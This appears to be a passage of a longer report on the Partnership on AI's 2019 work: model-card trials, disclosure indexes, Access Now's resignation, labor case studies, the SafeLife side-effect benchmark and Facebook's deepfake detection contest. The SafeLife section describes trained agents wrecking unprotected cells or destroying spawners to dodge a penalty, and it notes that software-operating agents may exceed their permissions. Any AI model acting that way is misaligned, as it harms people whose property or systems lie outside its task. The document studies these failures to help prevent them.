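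PAI held the second trial with a United Nations data center that arranges expert reviews of models for predicting humanitarian crises. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) reports surveys of three people before the trial and four midway through. Respondents rated time as the biggest burden of documentation. The risk that organizations submitting a model would leave unflattering facts off its model card also came up in the workshops. When PAI asked whether the trial had helped the center achieve its goals, one participant answered "Not yet" but called the trial a good starting point.

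Both trials relied on participants' opinions of the process. Neither tested whether readers understood a system better or whether the system itself improved, so their evidence falls well short of what PAI had said it would require. Neither took place at a large technology company.

Chang and Custis, both of PAI, interviewed 24 people who worked on documentation, eight of them at big technology companies. Many saw little reward in it. Engineers said it did not count toward promotion, and a startup founder called it a "luxury". Organizations had little motivation to make it a priority without a regulation or business requirement. Conditions across the industry were probably worse, since everyone interviewed already worked on documentation.

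The proposals that ABOUT ML drew on have clearly had more influence than ABOUT ML itself. Gebru and colleagues, who described PAI's project as building on the three templates, reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets internally by January 2020. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards, and notes that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, adopted model cards. The clearest known user of PAI's own guidance is the Irish startup. No known source shows a large Partner changing its documentation because of ABOUT ML, though discussions on the Steering Committee may have had unrecorded effects.

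### What developers disclose now

Leading developers now commonly publish a model card or "system card" with test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The cards often leave out a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

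Part of the drop may reflect new criteria and a different set of companies, but some disclosures did stop. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Four of PAI's founding companies are in the index, and their membership in PAI did not lead them to a common standard of disclosure. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Amazon, Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) were in a middle group that averaged 36.

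Smaller developers leave gaps too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 inventories that software generated from models on Hugging Face. Model card information was the least complete part, and intended uses and limitations were often missing. The study checked only whether an entry existed, not its quality. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found models often perform differently in independent use than their providers claim.

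The law now requires some of what was voluntary in 2019. *MÖVE* (2026) notes that Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act makes transparency a core duty for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must generally document how they trained and tested a model, and publish a summary of the training content. California's Senate Bill 53 requires some developers to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. Wan and colleagues report that the EU's transparency rules drew on the first edition of their index, but no known source traces either law to ABOUT ML.

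### Access Now's resignation

PAI's influence on its member companies was already in dispute in October 2020, when Access Now resigned after about a year as a Partner. Access Now wrote in its letter that it had joined hoping to affect corporate behavior, but had seen no sign that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Nor had PAI, in its view, got those companies to consult civil society systematically. It also saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It gave no examples, and it cannot have meant the number of such groups, since more than half of PAI's 100-plus members were by then nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat.

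In the letter, Access Now also described a disagreement about method. It wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, rather than guidance based on ethics or risk. It concluded that PAI, whose members held radically different views, could never produce documents that matched this position.

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that PAI had run programs for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. Lyons pointed to "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the deepfake detection contest. Lyons said PAI's work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. PAI had decided it was not necessarily in the best position to take a stance on facial recognition.

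Neither side offered much proof. Access Now drew on one year's experience, and nobody outside PAI can check a claim about unnamed companies. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, a bigger change than any Lyons cited. But they did so during mass protests, and VentureBeat does not credit PAI for the suspensions.

The letter does not mention ABOUT ML, whose first draft was still under revision. But the project is a good example of the guidance that Access Now found insufficient. A company could write an excellent model card for a facial recognition system and still sell the system for mass surveillance. Access Now wanted governments to forbid such sales.

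## The labor case studies, the SafeLife benchmark and the deepfake detection contest

Besides the criminal justice report and ABOUT ML, which both gave advice, PAI had three other projects from 2019 that mostly did not: a study of how three companies used AI, a safety test for AI agents, and the oversight of a contest that Facebook paid for.

### Three companies and their workers

Public debate about AI and jobs relied heavily on forecasts for whole economies. To see what happened inside individual companies, members of the labor group studied a steelmaker in the Netherlands, a bank in India and a biotechnology startup near San Francisco over six months in late 2018 and early 2019. They interviewed 25 people, and PAI listed them by job in *Methodology*.

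| Company | People interviewed | Workers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tata Steel Europe | 10: three senior executives, two managers, a technical director, and four data scientists and engineers | Steel plant operators |
| Axis Bank | 5: four senior executives and one employee of the chatbot's developer | Customer service agents |
| Zymergen | 10: three senior executives, five scientists and data scientists, and two business development staff | Lab technicians |

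Tata Steel Europe analyzed thousands of production variables to improve the recipes that determine the chemistry of its steel. It retrained its own employees to build the models, and plant operators could question the data scientists during "office hours". In the *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Study Compendium Synthesis*, PAI reported that these projects raised the company's EBITDA, a rough measure of cash flow, by about 13% with the same number of production staff. The projects usually paid for themselves in one to two years, compared with four to six years for one piece of plant equipment.

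Zymergen improved strains of microbes for industrial fermentation. Its software recommended experiments, and robots did much of the lab work. Managers reported that the company ran ten times as many experiments as a conventional lab and finished projects in three to five years instead of eight to ten. The core research teams were half the usual size, although they had more support staff.

All of these figures came from the companies, and PAI did no independent analysis of them. It also cautioned that AI alone could not explain the gains, because each company had changed other processes at the same time. The selection probably favored companies with good results. The group listed more than 100 candidates and picked three that were willing to take part, using its members' existing contacts. PAI acknowledged that companies might be more eager to talk if AI had worked well for them and had not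 eliminated jobs.

The missing interviews matter most in the Axis Bank case. The bank was growing quickly and would have needed more customer service staff under its old model, as PAI explained in *Axis Bank*. Its chatbot, Axis Aha!, was part of a plan to automate customer service and shrink the outsourced team. The plan worked, and the outside firm assigned fewer people to the bank's account. Yet one of PAI's three main findings across the companies was that there were "no reported layoffs to date". That finding can be consistent with the smaller team because the agents did not work for the bank. But nobody established whether the outside firm found them other work or dismissed them. In the extended case study, PAI (2019) attributed the lack of interviews at that firm to "access constraints".

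PAI also disclosed a conflict of interest. The consulting firm McKinsey co-authored the case studies and had invested in Zymergen, and McKinsey's Michael Chui co-chaired the group. A Princeton researcher led the writing of the Zymergen case, which gave it some distance from the investor. Still, the figures came from managers who were raising money. Zymergen announced $400 million in new investment in December 2018, during the project.

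Zymergen raised about $530 million by selling shares to the public in April 2021, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. In September 2024 it agreed to pay $30 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over what it had told investors in 2021 about Hyaline, a film for electronic screens (*In the Matter of Zymergen Inc*, New York University database entry, 2024). *Zymergen Pays $30 Million to Settle SEC’s Misleading IPO Charges* (Govind, 2024) reports that Zymergen relied on flawed assumptions when it claimed a $1 billion market for Hyaline, its only commercial product. The case did not involve the lab figures in PAI's study, which may well be accurate. But the number of experiments was a weak measure of productivity, because a company can run ten times as many and still have only one product to sell.

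When PAI published the studies, it suggested in *What are AI's Real-World Impacts on Labor and the Economy?* that future research should collect data directly from affected workers. PAI later did some of that research itself in a 2022 study of AI and job quality, which drew on the accounts of frontline workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States.

### A game for testing side effects

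The safety group's charter covered current uses of AI, in fields such as medicine and transportation, and more capable future systems. PAI wanted the group to consider who should define safety, which design and training methods make a system safe, how to measure whether those methods have worked, and what role certification should play. It also hoped to find practices that would work across fields.

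In December 2019, PAI released SafeLife, a benchmark that measures how well reinforcement learning agents avoid unwanted side effects. These software agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their designers can reward them for doing a task, but cannot list everything they should leave alone. In *Introducing SafeLife*, PAI gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its owner also wants it not to step on the cat or rob the grocer, but probably wouldn't think to say so.

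Earlier tests of such side effects used small, hand-made puzzles, which an agent could pass by learning the particular layout. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley, both of PAI, instead used Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. Each square of a grid is a cell that is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. SafeLife adds an agent that can move around the grid and create or destroy cells next to it. The agent earns three points for each new live cell in a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green cells don't affect its score. They represent everything the designers forgot to mention, and the benchmark tests whether the agent destroys them.

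To score the damage, the software runs a second copy of the level without the agent. It follows both copies for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and averages how often each square holds a green cell, because some patterns flicker or change at random and a single snapshot could be misleading. The software then calculates the least work needed to turn one average picture into the other, a measure called the earth mover's distance. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1. The published scores divide this total by the most damage possible on the level, so 0 is a perfect score.

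Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents on reward alone and others with an added penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. They tested the agents on 100 fixed levels per task.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static level | None | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2.0 | 27% | 0.13 |
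| Remove patterns, static level | None | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns, level with random growth | None | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Find the exit | None | 64% of levels | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% of levels | 0.65 |

On static levels, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer, but the agent worked more slowly and completed less of its task. The penalty did much worse on levels that changed by themselves. Cells called spawners kept producing harmless yellow cells, and the penalty counted that growth against the agent too, so the agent learned to destroy the spawners. On the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. On the exit task, even a slight penalty left most agents unable to get out and did not protect the green cells.

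Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a better penalty on SafeLife. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a second, arbitrary goal and charges it for actions that change how well it could pursue that goal:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Q is the agent's estimate of how much of the second goal it could achieve after either taking the action or doing nothing. λ sets the size of the penalty. If smashing a pattern would lower Q from 10 to 4 and λ is 0.1, the agent would lose 0.6 points. The idea is that destroying things tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once, including ones the designers care about but never specified.

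On all four tasks that Turner and colleagues tried, the method cut side effects to between 28% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's. On the task with random growth, the agent earned 11% more reward and caused 61% fewer side effects, although Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance. It earned less on one of the static tasks, and it stopped moving altogether when Turner and colleagues raised the penalty far enough. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but in a further experiment on the easiest task, agents using the method still did less damage than ordinary ones when every level was new.

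*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate "safety agent" that could work across tasks. It tested the agents on levels they had not seen in training.

Many of today's AI agents are language models that operate software, and SafeLife scores would be a poor guide to their behavior. A SafeLife agent starts untrained and learns only from points. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it may avoid deleting a customer's files even if it plays the game badly. It may also play perfectly and still exceed its permissions when operating software, which SafeLife does not test.

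The failures themselves are more relevant. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task has no incentive to protect anything else, and a crude penalty can stop it from acting or lead it to cause new damage. The scoring method could also be useful for current agents. Testers can run a simulated office with and without an agent and compare the results, but they would still have to decide which differences count as harm.

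### Facebook's contest and PAI's committee

The media group led by Facebook and WITNESS began by helping newsrooms and platforms work out how to authenticate video. On September 5, 2019, PAI gave its new steering committee the job of overseeing the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Entrants had to write software that recognized deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of people doing or saying things they never did.

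Facebook put more than $10 million into the effort, including the prizes and a new set of videos with paid actors (Facebook, 2019). By December the committee had nine member organizations: Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft; the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times; and the nonprofits First Draft, WITNESS and XPRIZE. They advised on scoring, the public leaderboard, entry requirements and access to the finished models, according to Claire Leibowicz, who ran PAI's media work (*On AI & Media Integrity*, 2019). The committee also considered how to allocate the challenge money, according to WITNESS (2020). PAI formed the committee too late for it to have a say in how Facebook built the dataset.

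That was a serious limit, since the videos largely determined what the detectors learned. The contest opened in December 2019 with more than 100,000 videos, and 2,114 participants took part. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model scored 82.56% on the public test videos. The organizers then tested the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, some from the internet. The winner scored 65.18% on these. It had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and another of the top five had been 37th.

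Meta called these percentages accuracy, but they may not be the share of videos that a model labeled correctly. The contest ranked entries by log loss, which penalizes a detector according to the probability it gave to the right answer. For a fake video, the penalty is 0.11 for an answer of "90% likely to be fake", 0.69 for "50%" and 2.30 for "10%". The winner's average penalty was 0.428, which converts back to a probability of 65.18%. That is exactly the published figure, so the figure is probably a kind of average confidence in the right answer. About 40% of submissions did worse than a program that answered "50%" for every video, according to results in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020).

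PAI published its lessons on March 12, 2020, before the contest ended. Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, described them as six insights with recommendations. The central message was that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups outside the largest companies needed better access to detection tools, while people making malicious fakes needed to be kept away from them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) sets out the advice in more detail:

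- Detection is only part of the answer. Someone made the politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk in a 2019 video simply by slowing it down, and many AI-generated videos are harmless.
- Datasets should resemble what circulates online, and scoring should allow for the fact that real videos far outnumber fakes.
- Developers should give trusted users the code first and publish it 6 to 12 months later, so that detectors get a head start.
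- Some prize money should reward tools that are easy to use and explain their results, for instance by marking the altered part of a picture.
- Outside groups should join before anyone designs the dataset, and organizers should allow time for them to build trust and agree on goals.

The more people have access to a deepfake detector, the easier it becomes to evade. The advice on delayed release addressed this problem, which Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) later named in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. After consulting ten people from the media, civil society and industry, they concluded that there was no single best way to handle it.

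Facebook paid for the contest, built the dataset, sat on the committee and entered its own model. It excluded itself from the prizes, and its final entry failed to run properly on the hidden test. PAI said that the committee and associated organizations would be "independently overseeing" the contest, which is hard to reconcile with the funder having a seat on the committee.

There is little evidence that outside members changed the contest. On joining, WITNESS said in *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* that it would press for tools that people outside the US and Europe could use, that explained their results, and that worked on the kinds of video those people face. Winners had to publish their code, as Facebook confirmed in *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), but Facebook had already made open-source tools a goal when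 it announced the contest. The organizers chose winners by log loss alone, with no credit for explanations. Facebook did improve the dataset after comments from academic advisers and partners, but no published account describes a rule change prompted by a civil society member's objection.

Outside members had more influence on the advice for future contests. WITNESS was pleased that many of the recommendations reflected its concerns, though it still worried about global access. The advice to consult people before designing a dataset seems to be an admission that they were consulted too late for this contest.

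Ochigame had argued that PAI's concessions on pretrial tools required its largest members to give up nothing. The deepfake contest was closer to a member's business, since manipulated video was a problem on Facebook's own platform. But it called for outsiders to build detectors and did not require Facebook to change how it handled misleading posts. WITNESS wanted platforms to deal urgently with "shallowfakes", ordinary videos with light edits or false captions. It cited a survey of coronavirus fact-checks in which 59% of the videos were existing footage that someone had altered or taken out of context, and a deepfake detector would miss most of that footage.

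Leibowicz returned to the contest in *Regulating Reality* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 people, 13 of them from organizations that took part in PAI's media projects. Leibowicz acknowledged that PAI's closeness to industry frustrated some people, but saw such tension as typical of groups that bring companies and their critics together. WITNESS has continued to press for wider access to detection tools. In *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, WITNESS's executive director, Sam Gregory, said that these tools had fallen behind AI-generated video and "are not in the hands of those who need them most".
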